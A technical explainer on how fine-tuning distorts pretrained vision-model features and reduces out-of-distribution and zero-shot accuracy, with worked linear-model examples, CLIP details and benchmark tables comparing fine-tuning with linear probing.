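# How fine-tuning distorts the features of pretrained vision models and narrows their zero-shot ability

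## Pretrained vision models, ways to adapt them, and what can be lost

A pretrained vision model is a neural network that has already been trained on a broad collection of images. A hospital or a mapping agency, for example, has its own images and categories, so it continues the training on a smaller labelled dataset. This is called fine-tuning. It takes far less computation than training from scratch and usually gives good accuracy on images like those in the smaller dataset. But it can also damage abilities the model already had. Accuracy may fall on images of the same categories in another style or from another place, and the model may become worse at recognising things that weren't part of the new task.

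### Features and a head

Image classifiers of this kind have two parts. A feature extractor, g, turns an image x into a vector of several hundred or a few thousand numbers, the features. A head, v, turns that vector into a score by taking a weighted sum. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, write this as

f(x) = v·g_B(x),

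where B stands for all the weights inside the extractor. With K classes there are K such vectors, v_1 to v_K, one score for each, and the highest score decides the prediction.

The extractor is much larger than the head. One common extractor has about 86 million weights and outputs 512 features per image, so a head for 1,000 classes adds only about half a million more. The head is also less powerful, because it can only draw flat boundaries through the feature space. It works well only if the extractor has already made the classes linearly separable, meaning that flat boundaries can separate their images.

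The experiments repeatedly use two families of extractor, convolutional networks and vision transformers (ViTs). ResNet-50 is a convolutional network with 50 layers. A ViT cuts the image into square patches and processes them together. In a name such as ViT-B/32, "B" stands for the "base" size and 32 is the side length of each patch in pixels.

### Three sources of pretrained features

Supervised pretraining uses images with human labels, most often the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet dataset. It trains the extractor and the head together, and whoever adapts the model later discards the old head. Its weakness is that the label list fixes in advance which distinctions training rewards.

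Self-supervised pretraining uses no labels. MoCo ("momentum contrast", from Facebook's AI laboratory) makes two randomly cropped and recoloured versions of each image and trains the extractor to give them similar features that differ from those of many other images. DINOv2, a later system from the same company (now Meta), trains a "student" network to reproduce the output of a "teacher" network that receives a different or less obscured view of the same image. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. Both methods produce an extractor with no classes attached, so a user has to train a head before it can classify images.

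Image-text pretraining replaces labels with captions. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced the best-known example, OpenAI's CLIP, which was trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. Much of the research on fine-tuning damage uses CLIP because it can classify images before any fine-tuning, which provides a clear baseline for comparison.

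### How CLIP trains and how it classifies

CLIP has an image encoder g and a text encoder h, which output vectors of the same length. Each training step takes a batch of N images x_1 to x_N with captions s_1 to s_N and proceeds as follows.

1. Compute g(x_i) for every image and h(s_j) for every caption, and scale each vector to length one.
2. Take the dot product of every image vector with every caption vector. This fills an N-by-N table of cosine similarities, with the true pairs on the diagonal.
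3. Multiply the table by a number a, which is itself learned, and call the entries S_ij.
4. For each image, turn its row into probabilities over the captions and charge a loss of −log( exp(S_ii) / Σ_j exp(S_ij) ). The loss is small when the true caption takes nearly all the probability.
5. Do the same down each column, so that each caption must also pick out its image, and average all 2N losses.

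This average is the contrastive loss. Lowering it pulls matching image and text vectors together and pushes mismatched ones apart.

Take a batch of three pairs, with invented similarities:

| | "a photo of a lemon" | "a photo of a school bus" | "a photo of a lighthouse" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lemon image | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Bus image | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Lighthouse image | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.29 |

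With a = 100, the lemon image's row becomes 27, 25 and 20, and the probabilities are about 0.88, 0.12 and 0.001. The loss for this row is −log 0.88, or 0.13. The other five losses (two rows and three columns) are all below 0.01, so most of the training signal from this batch comes from the yellow lemon image being too close to the caption about a yellow bus. The next update changes the weights of both encoders to move the two further apart.

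The same encoders can also classify images. A user who wants to tell lemons, school buses and lighthouses apart writes a caption for each and passes the captions through the text encoder. The three resulting vectors, v_k = h(s_k), form the classification head. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, make them the columns of a matrix W and write the classifier as f(x) = g(x)ᵀW. If a new photograph has similarities of 0.21, 0.22 and 0.26 with the three captions, the classifier picks "lighthouse", which has the highest. This is called zero-shot classification because nothing was trained on lighthouses for this task. Adding a fourth class requires only one more caption. People often average the vectors of several phrasings ("a photo of a lemon", "a picture of a lemon"), which improves accuracy somewhat.

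The zero-shot classifier therefore has the same form as any other head on features, but its weights come from text rather than from labelled images. It works only as long as the image encoder and the text encoder map matching images and text to nearby points in their shared embedding space.

### Which weights move

In zero-shot use, no weights move. The extractor keeps its pretrained weights, B_0, and the text encoder supplies the head.

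Linear probing trains only the head, v, and keeps the extractor frozen. The user runs the labelled images through the extractor and fits v to the resulting features, usually by logistic regression. With the extractor fixed, this is a convex problem, so gradient descent cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution*, point out that a probe initialised with CLIP's text-derived head is the zero-shot classifier until training begins.

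Full fine-tuning updates all the parameters of f. B starts at B_0, and gradient descent changes B and the head v together to lower the loss on the labelled images. The head can start from random numbers, zero, CLIP's text vectors, or a finished linear probe, and Kumar and colleagues trace much of the damage to a bad starting head. When the model is CLIP, the text encoder normally plays no part in training except to supply a starting head.

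Papers define "fine-tuning" differently. Wortsman and colleagues use it both for training all the weights, which they call "end-to-end", and for training only the last layer, while Kumar and colleagues use it only for training all the weights.

### Shifted images and other tasks

Researchers ask two different questions about a fine-tuned model, and both often go under the name of robustness or generalisation.

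One possible loss is in accuracy on the same classes in different kinds of images. Let P_id be the distribution the fine-tuning data came from. In-distribution (ID) accuracy is accuracy on new test images from P_id. Out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is accuracy on the same task with images from another distribution, P_ood. For example, a model fine-tuned on photographs of lemons might be tested on a drawing of a lemon, with "lemon" still among its possible answers.

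The other question is whether a model fine-tuned on ImageNet can still handle different classes, such as types of land use in satellite images or German traffic signs. The fine-tuned classifier cannot do this as it stands, because its head has outputs only for the ImageNet classes. It needs a new head, built from text or trained as a probe, and the result then depends on that head as well as on the features. An image-text model's zero-shot breadth is the range of tasks it handles well with heads built from text. I see no reason why a model that does well on sketches of lemons must also do well on traffic signs, or the reverse, so each question needs its own evidence.

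"Out-of-distribution" here means outside the fine-tuning data, though the pretraining data may well have covered it. Kumar and colleagues assume that pretraining included unlabelled or loosely labelled images from both P_id and P_ood, so the pretrained model already has features for P_ood that fine-tuning can damage. The terms "in-distribution" and "out-of-distribution" fit zero-shot models awkwardly because those models haven't been trained on P_id either, so Wortsman and colleagues prefer "reference" and "shifted". Papers also classify some datasets differently. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) lists ImageNet-V2 as in-distribution, while most work on fine-tuning counts it as a mild shift.

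### The recurring test sets

ImageNet has over a million training images in 1,000 classes and a standard test set of 50,000. Five other sets reuse its classes:

- ImageNet-V2: 10,000 new photographs, for which Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, repeated the original collection process as closely as they could.
- ImageNet-R: 30,000 paintings, toys, cartoons and other renditions of 200 classes, from Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*.
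- ImageNet-Sketch: 50,000 black-and-white sketches, 50 for each of the 1,000 classes, from *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (2019).
- ImageNet-A: 7,500 unedited photographs from 200 classes, which Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, selected because ResNet-50 classifiers got them wrong.
- ObjectNet: crowd-sourced photographs with controlled backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints, as *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021) describes it; 113 of its classes overlap with ImageNet's.

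An average over these sets hides some oddities. ImageNet-R includes line drawings from an earlier collection, apparently ImageNet-Sketch, so the two sets are not independent. ImageNet-A was built to be hard for one type of network, and its difficulty for other types has to be measured. Scoring also differs. On ImageNet-R, *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) lets a model choose only among the 200 classes present, which is easier than choosing among 1,000.

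Smaller benchmarks pair a fine-tuning set with a shifted test set:

| Fine-tuning data | Shifted test data |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small images in ten classes such as "dog" and "airplane" | CIFAR-10.1, 2,000 new images from a near-repeat of the collection process |
| CIFAR-10 | STL, a separate dataset, without its "monkey" class |
| Living-17, 17 animal groups, with black and sloth bears under "bear" | The same groups with other members, such as brown and polar bears |
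| Entity-30, 30 broad categories such as "fruit" and "insect" | The same categories with other members |
| DomainNet, sketches | Photographs, clip art and paintings of the same categories |
| FMoW, satellite images of North America in 62 categories | Satellite images of Africa and Europe |

To test performance on other tasks, researchers use datasets with unrelated classes. EuroSAT has satellite images of landscapes in 10 classes, and RESISC45 has aerial and satellite scenes in 45. GTSRB covers 43 German traffic signs, DTD 47 textures, and Stanford Cars 196 classes of car. MNIST consists of handwritten digits and SVHN of house numbers in street photographs. CIFAR-100 is similar to CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. Whether a dataset tests for shift or for breadth depends on what the model was fine-tuned on. Satellite images test for shift if the model was fine-tuned on other satellite images with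 the same labels, and for breadth if it was fine-tuned on ImageNet.

### A loss compared with what?

A fine-tuned model can look damaged or improved depending on the comparison, and the literature uses three reference points.

The linear probe is the natural baseline for a fine-tuned model's OOD accuracy. Both start from the same pretrained extractor and use the same labelled images, so if the fine-tuned model does worse on shifted data, the likely cause is that fine-tuning can change the extractor, B. Feature distortion, the uneven change of features during fine-tuning, is an explanation for this gap. The comparison works for any pretrained extractor, including MoCo and DINOv2.

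The zero-shot model is available only for CLIP and similar models. It uses no labels from the task, so a fine-tuned model that is less accurate on shifted images has lost accuracy the user had before fine-tuning. But the two models differ in both their features and their head, so the difference in accuracy doesn't show how much of the loss comes from each.

For other tasks the reference point is the pretrained model's own probe accuracy on other data. Mukhoti and colleagues take a dataset D that played no part in the fine-tuning, train one probe on D with the pretrained features and another with the fine-tuned features, and subtract:

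Δ_LP = (probe accuracy on D after fine-tuning) − (probe accuracy on D before fine-tuning).

They call a negative Δ_LP concept forgetting. They use probes because fine-tuning the image encoder alone can misalign it with the text encoder, which would lower zero-shot accuracy even if the classes in D remained perfectly separable. But each probe needs labels from D, so Δ_LP can stay near zero even when a user who supplies only class names gets much less accurate predictions than before.

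Wortsman and colleagues add a further yardstick, effective robustness. Among models trained only on the reference data, accuracy on that data predicts accuracy on shifted data quite well; call the predicted value β. Effective robustness is the amount by which a model beats the prediction:

ρ(f) = Acc_shift(f) − β(Acc_ref(f)).

Suppose fine-tuning raises a model's reference accuracy from 75% to 85%, which raises its predicted accuracy on shifted images from 50% to 62%. Its effective robustness then drops from 20 points to 8, even though its actual accuracy on shifted images stays at 70%.

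## Feature distortion in a two-layer linear model

Full fine-tuning has more freedom than linear probing, so it is surprising that it can do worse on shifted images. To find the cause, Kumar and colleagues studied the smallest model that has both an extractor and a head, a matrix followed by a vector. This model computes only linear functions of its input, so it would be very poor at recognising objects in images. But as in a deep network, its layers learn at the same time, the update to each depends on the current value of the other, and many different final weights fit the training data equally well.

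### The premises

The theory assumes the following.

1. The extractor is a matrix B with k rows and d columns. It turns an input x of d numbers into k features, Bx, and the prediction is f(x) = vᵀBx. The task is regression with squared error.
2. One noise-free rule generates every label, in training and in later use: y = v∗ᵀB∗x. As a single vector, the rule is w∗ = B∗ᵀv∗.
3. Pretraining has almost found B∗. The pretrained matrix B_0 and B∗ both have orthonormal rows, and ‖B_0 − UB∗‖ ≤ ε for some rotation U. The rotation does no harm, because a head can undo it.
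4. The training inputs, which form the n rows of a matrix X, span only an m-dimensional subspace S of the input space, with m < d − k. Kumar and colleagues suggest sizes such as d = 10,000, m = 5,000 and k = 100.
5. OOD inputs vary in every direction. Some of those directions lie in S⊥, the set of directions orthogonal to all the training inputs. Formally, the matrix Σ = E[xxᵀ] for OOD inputs is invertible.
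6. Training follows gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the steps become infinitely small. The head starts at zero or at random.

Neither the labels nor the training loss carries any information about S⊥, so a model can be accurate there only because of what pretraining put into B_0. Fine-tuning and training from scratch minimise the same loss and can both bring it to zero. They differ only in their initial weights, so a proof has to follow the path the weights take during training. That path has no closed form, so Kumar and colleagues use quantities that stay constant along it.

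### Which features the gradient can change

Let r = XBᵀv − Y be the vector of training errors. The loss is ‖r‖², and gradient flow moves the weights at the rates

dv/dt = −2BXᵀr and dB/dt = −2v rᵀX.

The row vector rᵀX is a sum of the training inputs, each weighted by its error, so it always lies in S. Now take an input u in S⊥. It is orthogonal to every row of X, hence Xu = 0, and

(dB/dt)u = −2v rᵀXu = 0.

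The features of u keep their pretrained values throughout training, so Bu = B_0u. Any other input is the sum of a part in S and a part in S⊥, and training can change only the features of the part in S.

This uneven change is feature distortion. Training changes the features of inputs like the training data more than those of inputs unlike it, which in this model don't change at all. The unevenness causes the damage, because the same head has to work for both kinds of input. If training had doubled all the features, halving the head's weights would have restored every prediction. But no change to the head can make up for doubling the features in only some input directions.

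The prediction for u still changes, because it equals vᵀB_0u and training changes v. An input like u, which had no influence on training, keeps its old features, but the new head was fitted to the features of the training inputs.

### Why the head and the features move together

None of this would matter if the head did all the learning and B barely moved. The two rates above rule that out. Differentiating vvᵀ and BBᵀ gives the same expression twice:

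d(vvᵀ)/dt = d(BBᵀ)/dt = −2(BXᵀr vᵀ + v rᵀXBᵀ).

The difference vvᵀ − BBᵀ is therefore constant throughout fine-tuning. Kumar and colleagues take this "balancedness" invariant from earlier work on linear networks. It means that the head cannot grow unless the features grow with it. A head that starts at zero has to grow a lot, so the feature extractor changes a lot too.

### A two-dimensional case by hand

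Suppose inputs have two coordinates and the model has one feature, so B is a pair (b_1, b_2) and v is a number. Pretraining is perfect, with B_0 = w∗ = (0.8, 0.6), and the right head is v∗ = 1. The training set has one input, (1, 0), with target 0.8, so S is the horizontal axis. The OOD test input is (0, 1), whose true label is 0.6.

Linear probing keeps b_1 at 0.8 and adjusts v until 0.8v = 0.8. It ends at v = 1, which gives the correct rule for every input.

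Fine-tuning from v = 0 leaves b_2 at 0.6, because the training input has no vertical part. The other two numbers change at the rates

dv/dt = 2b_1(0.8 − vb_1) and db_1/dt = 2v(0.8 − vb_1).

At the start, v grows at a rate of 1.28 and b_1 does not grow. Once v is positive, b_1 grows too, and both continue until vb_1 = 0.8. Since b_2 is constant, the invariant reduces to v² − b_1² = −0.64. Together with vb_1 = 0.8, this gives b_1²(b_1² − 0.64) = 0.64, so they stop at b_1 ≈ 1.087 and v ≈ 0.736.

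The model now fits the training input exactly, but for the input (0, 1) it predicts 0.6 × 0.736 ≈ 0.44 instead of 0.6. Training fit the example partly by increasing b_1, so the head stopped short of 1, and the weight on the vertical coordinate did not grow to compensate. Stopping earlier would not have helped, because the prediction for (0, 1) is 0.6v, which rises from 0 to 0.44 during training and is closest to 0.6 at the end.

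If B_0 had pointed exactly along the horizontal axis, changing b_1 would only have rescaled the features, and probing and fine-tuning would have produced the same predictions. Fine-tuning distorts the features if B_0 is tilted even slightly from that axis.

### The general bound

Theorem 3.3 extends the example to any number of dimensions. Let R_0 be the space that the rows of B_0 span. If cos θ_max(R_0, S⊥) > 0, then at every time t during fine-tuning

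√L_ood(t) ≥ √σ_min(Σ) · [ C · (cos θ_max(R_0, S⊥) / √k) · min(φ, φ²/‖w∗‖) / (1 + ‖w∗‖)² − ε ].

L_ood is the mean squared error on OOD inputs, and the other quantities are these:

- σ_min(Σ), the smallest singular value of Σ, measures how much OOD inputs vary in the direction where they vary least.
- φ² = |(v_0ᵀv∗)² − (v∗ᵀv∗)²| is the head alignment error, which compares the starting head v_0 with the right one. A zero head gives φ = ‖v∗‖². For a Gaussian random head of any variance, Kumar and colleagues prove that φ is unlikely to be small.
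- θ_max is the largest principal angle between the pretrained features and the unseen directions. To find its cosine, project every unit vector in R_0 onto S⊥ and take the length of the shortest projection. In the worked example it is 0.6. If it is positive, some input in S⊥ can produce any given combination of the k features.
- ε is the pretraining error from premise 3.
- C is a universal constant. Kumar and colleagues leave it out of the printed inequality, though their proof absorbs constants freely.

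The theorem's lower bound can fail if its constant C is set to 1. Suppose we change the two-dimensional case to B_0 = w∗ = (0.995, 0.1), with OOD inputs that vary equally in both directions. Fine-tuning from zero then ends with a root error of 0.0215, but the formula with C = 1 gives a lower bound of 0.025. The theorem shows how the error scales and that it cannot vanish, but it doesn't give a numerical lower bound.

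Suppose pretraining is perfect (ε = 0) and coordinates are chosen so that B_0 = B∗. The proof works backwards from the assumption that, at some moment, the learned rule Bᵀv lies within a small distance Δ of w∗.

1. Inputs in S⊥ still have their pretrained features, and between them they reach all k feature directions. Good predictions on them are possible only if v is close to v∗, within Δ/cos θ_max.
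2. If v is close to v∗ and Bᵀv is close to w∗, then Bᵀv∗ must also be close to w∗, which is B_0ᵀv∗. The invariant limits the size of B, so the small error in v cannot blow up at this point.
3. Multiplying the invariant by v∗ on both sides gives (vᵀv∗)² − ‖Bᵀv∗‖² = (v_0ᵀv∗)² − ‖B_0ᵀv∗‖². The two norms nearly cancel, and vᵀv∗ is nearly v∗ᵀv∗. So (v_0ᵀv∗)² must have been close to (v∗ᵀv∗)² from the start, which means that φ is small.

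If φ is not small, Δ cannot be small at any moment. The last step uses L_ood ≥ σ_min(Σ)‖Bᵀv − w∗‖². (Kumar and colleagues print this inequality the wrong way round, and the gradient in their main text has a flipped sign. Neither error affects the result.) If the head stays wrong, the model makes errors on the unchanged features in S⊥. If the head moves all the way to v∗, its movement changes the features in S so much that the model fails there.

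The bound guarantees only a small error compared with labels of typical size 1. With the suggested sizes and a randomly placed S, cos θ_max is roughly 0.6, ignoring logarithmic factors. If ‖w∗‖ = 1 and the head starts at zero, the main term is (0.6/10/4)C, or 0.015C. A pretraining error ε of more than about 0.015C therefore makes the right-hand side negative, and the bound then excludes nothing. The theorem establishes that the damage exists under near-perfect pretraining but gives little idea of how large it is.

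The bound can also miss damage entirely. If the head of the two-dimensional model starts at v = −1, the alignment error is |(−1)² − 1²| = 0, so the bound guarantees nothing. Fine-tuning from this start conserves v² − b_1² = 0.36, so v² can never fall below 0.36. The head rises from −1 to −0.6 but cannot cross zero, so the feature has to change sign instead: b_1 falls from 0.8 through zero to −0.8, while v returns to −1. The model then outputs the correct 0.8 on the training input, but −0.6 instead of 0.6 on the input (0, 1). The bound misses this error because the definition of φ squares v_0ᵀv∗, which discards its sign.

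Kumar and colleagues conjecture that the bound could use the smallest principal angle instead of the largest. With the largest angle, a single feature direction that lies wholly inside S makes the cosine zero, even if the other k − 1 features are badly distorted. Using the smallest angle would mean errors in every direction outside the training span, whereas the present proof shows errors only in some. Their proof technique depends on the largest angle, and they do not have an alternative.

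### Probing outside the span, fine-tuning inside it

Comparing fine-tuning with probing requires an upper bound for probing as well as the lower bound for fine-tuning. For this comparison, Kumar and colleagues also assume that training inputs come from a continuous distribution on S, with k < m < d − k and at least m examples. They further assume that no true feature direction is orthogonal to S or to S⊥, which holds with probability 1 for a randomly chosen S.

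With B frozen, the best head is the solution of an ordinary least-squares problem. Its OOD error shrinks to zero along with the pretraining error ε. Fine-tuning's error doesn't, because its lower bound tends to a positive number as ε goes to zero. Theorem 3.5 puts the two facts together:

L_ood(probing) / L_ood(fine-tuning at its best moment) → 0 in probability, as B_0 → B∗.

Even if someone used OOD labels to choose the ideal stopping time, fine-tuning would still do worse than probing, by a factor that grows as pretraining improves. For Gaussian inputs, a second version of the result doesn't require taking a limit. It shows that, with high probability, probing has lower OOD error than fine-tuning whenever ε is below a threshold proportional to cos θ_max(R∗, S⊥) · cos² θ_max(R∗, S) / (√k log n), where R∗ is the row space of B∗. The constants are again unspecified, so one cannot check whether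 a particular pretrained model meets the condition.

The order reverses on new inputs from the training distribution, where fine-tuning has lower error than linear probing. Proposition 3.6 covers the case where pretraining is slightly wrong, so that no head on B_0 reproduces w∗ exactly. A probe can adjust only k numbers to match a rule on an m-dimensional space, and m is larger than k, so some error almost always remains. Fine-tuning can also change B, and the proposition assumes that it converges to a local minimum. In a two-layer linear network with this loss, every local minimum is a global one, and a global minimum fits all the training examples. Those examples span S, so the fine-tuned model is correct on all of S. Its ID error is therefore zero, while the probe's is positive, with probability 1.

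The worked example shows only the OOD half of this trade-off. It has m = k = 1, so a probe can fit the training direction perfectly and fine-tuning has no ID advantage to gain. (It also has m = d − k, a boundary case that the proof of Theorem 3.3 still allows.)

Both results concern a head that starts far from v∗. Fine-tuning changes the extractor little when the head starts near v∗, which is the reasoning behind LP-FT.

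### Changing the premises one at a time

The table shows the effect of each premise in two dimensions. In every case, the training example is (1, 0) with target 0.8, and the prediction is for (0, 1), where the true answer is 0.6.

| Pretrained features B_0 | Starting head | Probing | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.6), perfect | 0 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| (0.8, 0.6), perfect | −1 | 0.60 | −0.60 |
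| (0.6, 0.8), tilted upwards | 0 | 1.07 | 0.64 |
| (0.96, 0.28), tilted downwards | 0 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| (1.6, 1.2), right direction, doubled | 0 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| (0.4, 0.3), right direction, halved | 0 | 0.60 | 0.26 |
| (0.8, 0.6), head learning 10 times faster | 0 | 0.60 | 0.56 |

When the pretrained features B_0 tilt upwards, probing extrapolates the tilt and overshoots. Fine-tuning still shrinks the head, and here the shrinkage cancels most of the pretraining error. When B_0 tilts downwards, the two errors add up, and fine-tuning does worse than an already bad probe. So when the features are poor, neither method is guaranteed to do better. The minus sign in front of ε in Theorem 3.3 allows for the case where the errors cancel. Kumar and colleagues think such cancellation is unlikely in high dimensions and hope that later work will prove this. In deep networks, though, they found that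 switching to a weaker MoCo checkpoint made fine-tuning outperform probing.

Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025) reach a related conclusion in *Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks*. They use "fine-tuning" to mean training on top of frozen features, which is closer to linear probing. For infinitely wide linear networks, they prove that frozen features from pretraining on unlimited data always beat untrained ones, provided the two tasks have something in common. For example, if the tasks are identical and the new one supplies half as many examples as there are input dimensions, the test loss is 0.5 with untrained features and, by their formula, 0.125 with moderately strong feature learning in pretraining. With little pretraining data, the frozen features contain noise from that small sample and can do worse than no pretraining at all. In that case, training the features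 on the new task often helps. These results concern test data from the new task's own distribution, so they support the premise that features must be good before freezing them helps, but they don't address the OOD comparison.

The doubled and halved rows show that the assumption of orthonormal rows matters for fine-tuning. A probe makes identical predictions with (1.6, 1.2) and (0.8, 0.6) because they point the same way, but fine-tuning gives different predictions. Large features need only a small head, so the head changes less and b_1 hardly moves. Small features need a larger head, so both the head and b_1 move further, and fine-tuning loses more than half of the correct answer.

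Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026) focus on such scales in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*. They analyse diagonal linear networks, which multiply each input coordinate by its own two weights, one from each layer. The balance between the layers is again constant during training, so a choice made before pretraining still affects fine-tuning. Smaller initial weights in the earlier layer let the network both reuse its pretrained features and refine them. They judge success by error on the fine-tuning task itself, so their best setting may not be best for OOD data. But their results do show that B_0 alone does not fully describe the starting point.

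In the last row, the head's learning rate is ten times that of the features. The constant quantity becomes v²/10 − b_1², so a given increase in v² changes b_1² by only a tenth as much as before, and most of the error disappears.

### When the training data span everything

If the two-dimensional case has a second training example, (0, 1) with target 0.6, then S is the whole plane, S⊥ contains only the zero vector, and a model that fits both examples matches w∗. The problem disappears when the training examples span the whole space and their labels have no noise.

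To make the example more like real data, let the second input be (0, 0.1), with target 0.06. The gradient now changes b_2, but at about a hundredth of the rate it would with the full-sized input (0, 1). Fine-tuning first fits the large example and passes through roughly the same state as before, with a prediction of about 0.44 for (0, 1). The prediction then rises slowly towards 0.6. Features along directions in which the training data vary only slightly still change, but slowly, so the claim that no stopping time helps is false in this example, where training for longer helps.

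Taken literally, premise 4 fails for large image datasets. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, and ImageNet's training set has over a million images, enough to span that space. Kumar and colleagues mention another reading, based on the neural tangent kernel, an approximation that treats a network as linear in its weights near the starting point. Under this reading, d is the number of weights, which is in the tens of millions, so the training set spans only a small part of the space. They suggest extending their proofs to this case in future work, but for now the theorem applies to deep networks only by analogy.

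### When the network is not linear

This mechanism only partly carries over to nonlinear networks. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) outputs its input when it is positive and zero otherwise. In a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs, the gradient for the hidden weights is still a weighted sum of training inputs, so an input orthogonal to all of them keeps its features exactly. But if an input lies partly in S, we can no longer treat its parts inside and outside S separately, because the ReLU acts on their sum. In deeper networks, the exact result fails beyond the first layer. Later layers receive ReLU outputs, which are never negative, so two images have orthogonal activations only if they activate entirely different units. We should expect the features of unfamiliar images to change, but less than those of familiar ones.

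The coupling between layers carries over better to ReLU networks. Anguita and colleagues point out that the sizes of the two layers' weights follow the same equations, and keep the same balance, as in a diagonal linear network. But the directions of the hidden weights now follow their own equations.

The linear theory assumes that the pretrained model has nearly every feature the task needs (Premise 3). In *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, Boursier and Flammarion (2026) studied a case where one feature is missing and fine-tuning has to learn it without damaging the others.

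Boursier and Flammarion's experiment used 500-dimensional Gaussian inputs and labels that depended on 21 hidden features. The network started with 20 of them exactly right and a tiny, randomly oriented unit in place of the last, then trained on 4,000 examples. To measure distortion, they refitted only the output weights to the 20-feature pretraining task, using the fine-tuned features, and recorded the remaining error. Full fine-tuning distorted the old features from the beginning, and its test loss rose as the network overfitted. Fine-tuning from a probed head ended with a similar amount of distortion, which the linear theory with perfect features does not predict. Linear probing caused no distortion but could not represent the missing feature, so its test loss plateaued. When the output weights learned much faster than the hidden weights, the network learned the new feature and kept the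 old ones almost intact.

The 4,000 inputs in this experiment span all 500 dimensions, so no input direction was unseen, and distortion still occurred. The network has 10,521 weights, far more than 4,000 examples can determine. This fits the reading in which d counts weights rather than pixels. But all the inputs came from the same distribution, so the experiment doesn't directly measure accuracy under distribution shift.

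Boursier and Flammarion's proof applies in the limit where the output weights adjust infinitely fast and the new unit starts infinitely small. It also assumes orthonormal features and an input dimension of at least a constant times the square of the number of old features. Under those conditions, the old features stay fixed and the new one emerges from a number of examples proportional to the input dimension. They observe in simulation, but do not prove, that ordinary full fine-tuning distorts features in a ReLU network. Kumar and colleagues also list nonlinear activations as an open question, along with separate learning rates for each layer and explicit regularisation.

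## Accuracy on shifted data: fine-tuning against linear probing and zero-shot use

The linear theory predicts that, when the pretrained features are good, fine-tuning is more accurate than linear probing on data like the training set but less accurate on data far from it. Kumar and colleagues tested this on deep networks, using six fine-tuning datasets and ten shifted test sets. Fine-tuning averaged 85.1% accuracy on in-distribution data, compared with 82.9% for probing, but 59.3% on the shifted test sets, compared with 66.2% for probing.

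### The ten-shift experiment

Because the theory assumes good features, Kumar and colleagues chose a pretrained model to suit each dataset. For CIFAR-10, Living-17 and Entity-30 they used a ResNet-50 pretrained with MoCo-v2 on unlabelled ImageNet images. For DomainNet they used CLIP's ResNet-50, since CLIP's training data included sketch-like images as well as photographs. For FMoW they used a model pretrained on unlabelled satellite images, and for ImageNet they used CLIP's ViT-B/16. The results therefore apply when the pretrained model suits the data, and don't show how often linear probing would beat fine-tuning with an arbitrary model.

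Fine-tuning ran for 20 or 50 epochs (passes through the training data), at six learning rates with three random seeds each. The learning rate and stopping point were chosen by accuracy on held-out ID images. The probe was a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, and the strength of that penalty was also chosen by ID accuracy. Because ImageNet is far larger, fine-tuning on it ran for ten epochs at three learning rates, once each. OOD images were used only for the final measurement, which matches the situation of a user with no labelled examples of the shift.

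Another difference on ImageNet was that fine-tuning used randomly cropped and flipped images, while the probe used plain ones. When Kumar and colleagues removed the cropping and flipping, fine-tuning did worse on both ID and OOD images, so this difference does not explain why it was less accurate than the probe on OOD images.

| Fine-tuning data → shifted test data | ID, fine-tuned | ID, probed | OOD, fine-tuned | OOD, probed | Probe's OOD lead |
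|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet sketches → other styles | 84.5 | 89.4 | 55.5 | 79.7 | 24.2 |
| ImageNet → ImageNet-R | 81.7 | 79.7 | 52.4 | 70.6 | 18.2 |
| ImageNet → ImageNet-A | 81.7 | 79.7 | 27.8 | 45.7 | 17.9 |
| ImageNet → ImageNet-Sketch | 81.7 | 79.7 | 40.5 | 46.4 | 5.9 |
| FMoW, North America → Africa and Europe | 56.5 | 49.1 | 32.0 | 36.6 | 4.6 |
| Living-17 → other members | 97.1 | 96.5 | 77.8 | 82.2 | 4.4 |
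| CIFAR-10 → STL | 97.3 | 91.8 | 82.4 | 85.1 | 2.7 |
| Entity-30 → other members | 93.6 | 90.6 | 60.7 | 63.2 | 2.5 |
| ImageNet → ImageNet-V2 | 81.7 | 79.7 | 71.5 | 69.7 | −1.8 |
| CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-10.1 | 97.3 | 91.8 | 92.3 | 82.7 | −9.6 |

Linear probing beat fine-tuning in eight of the ten rows. Its average lead was 6.9 points, but most of that average comes from large gaps on DomainNet, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, all with CLIP models. The median lead was 4.5 points. The rows are also not fully independent, because the four ImageNet rows test the same fine-tuned model.

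DomainNet is the most extreme case. Fine-tuning was less accurate than linear probing even on ID sketches, so there was no trade-off. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the training set, with about 20,000 images, was too small. That can't be the whole reason, since FMoW's training set is about the same size and fine-tuning was 7.4 points more accurate there on ID images. The DomainNet probe, trained only on sketches, classified 87.2% of photographs correctly, close to its 89.4% on new sketches. The fine-tuned model classified only 55.3% of the photographs correctly.

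Although fine-tuning did worse than linear probing in these comparisons, it still kept much of the benefit of pretraining. On Living-17, a network trained from scratch reached 58.2% OOD accuracy, nearly 20 points below the fine-tuned model.

### When fine-tuning wins

Fine-tuning did better on CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNet-V2, the two test sets whose makers tried to repeat the original collection process. This fits the premise that OOD inputs must contain directions the training data barely cover. When the new images closely resemble the old ones, what the model learned during fine-tuning mostly carries over. Fine-tuning's lead widened from 5.5 points on CIFAR-10 to 9.6 on CIFAR-10.1.

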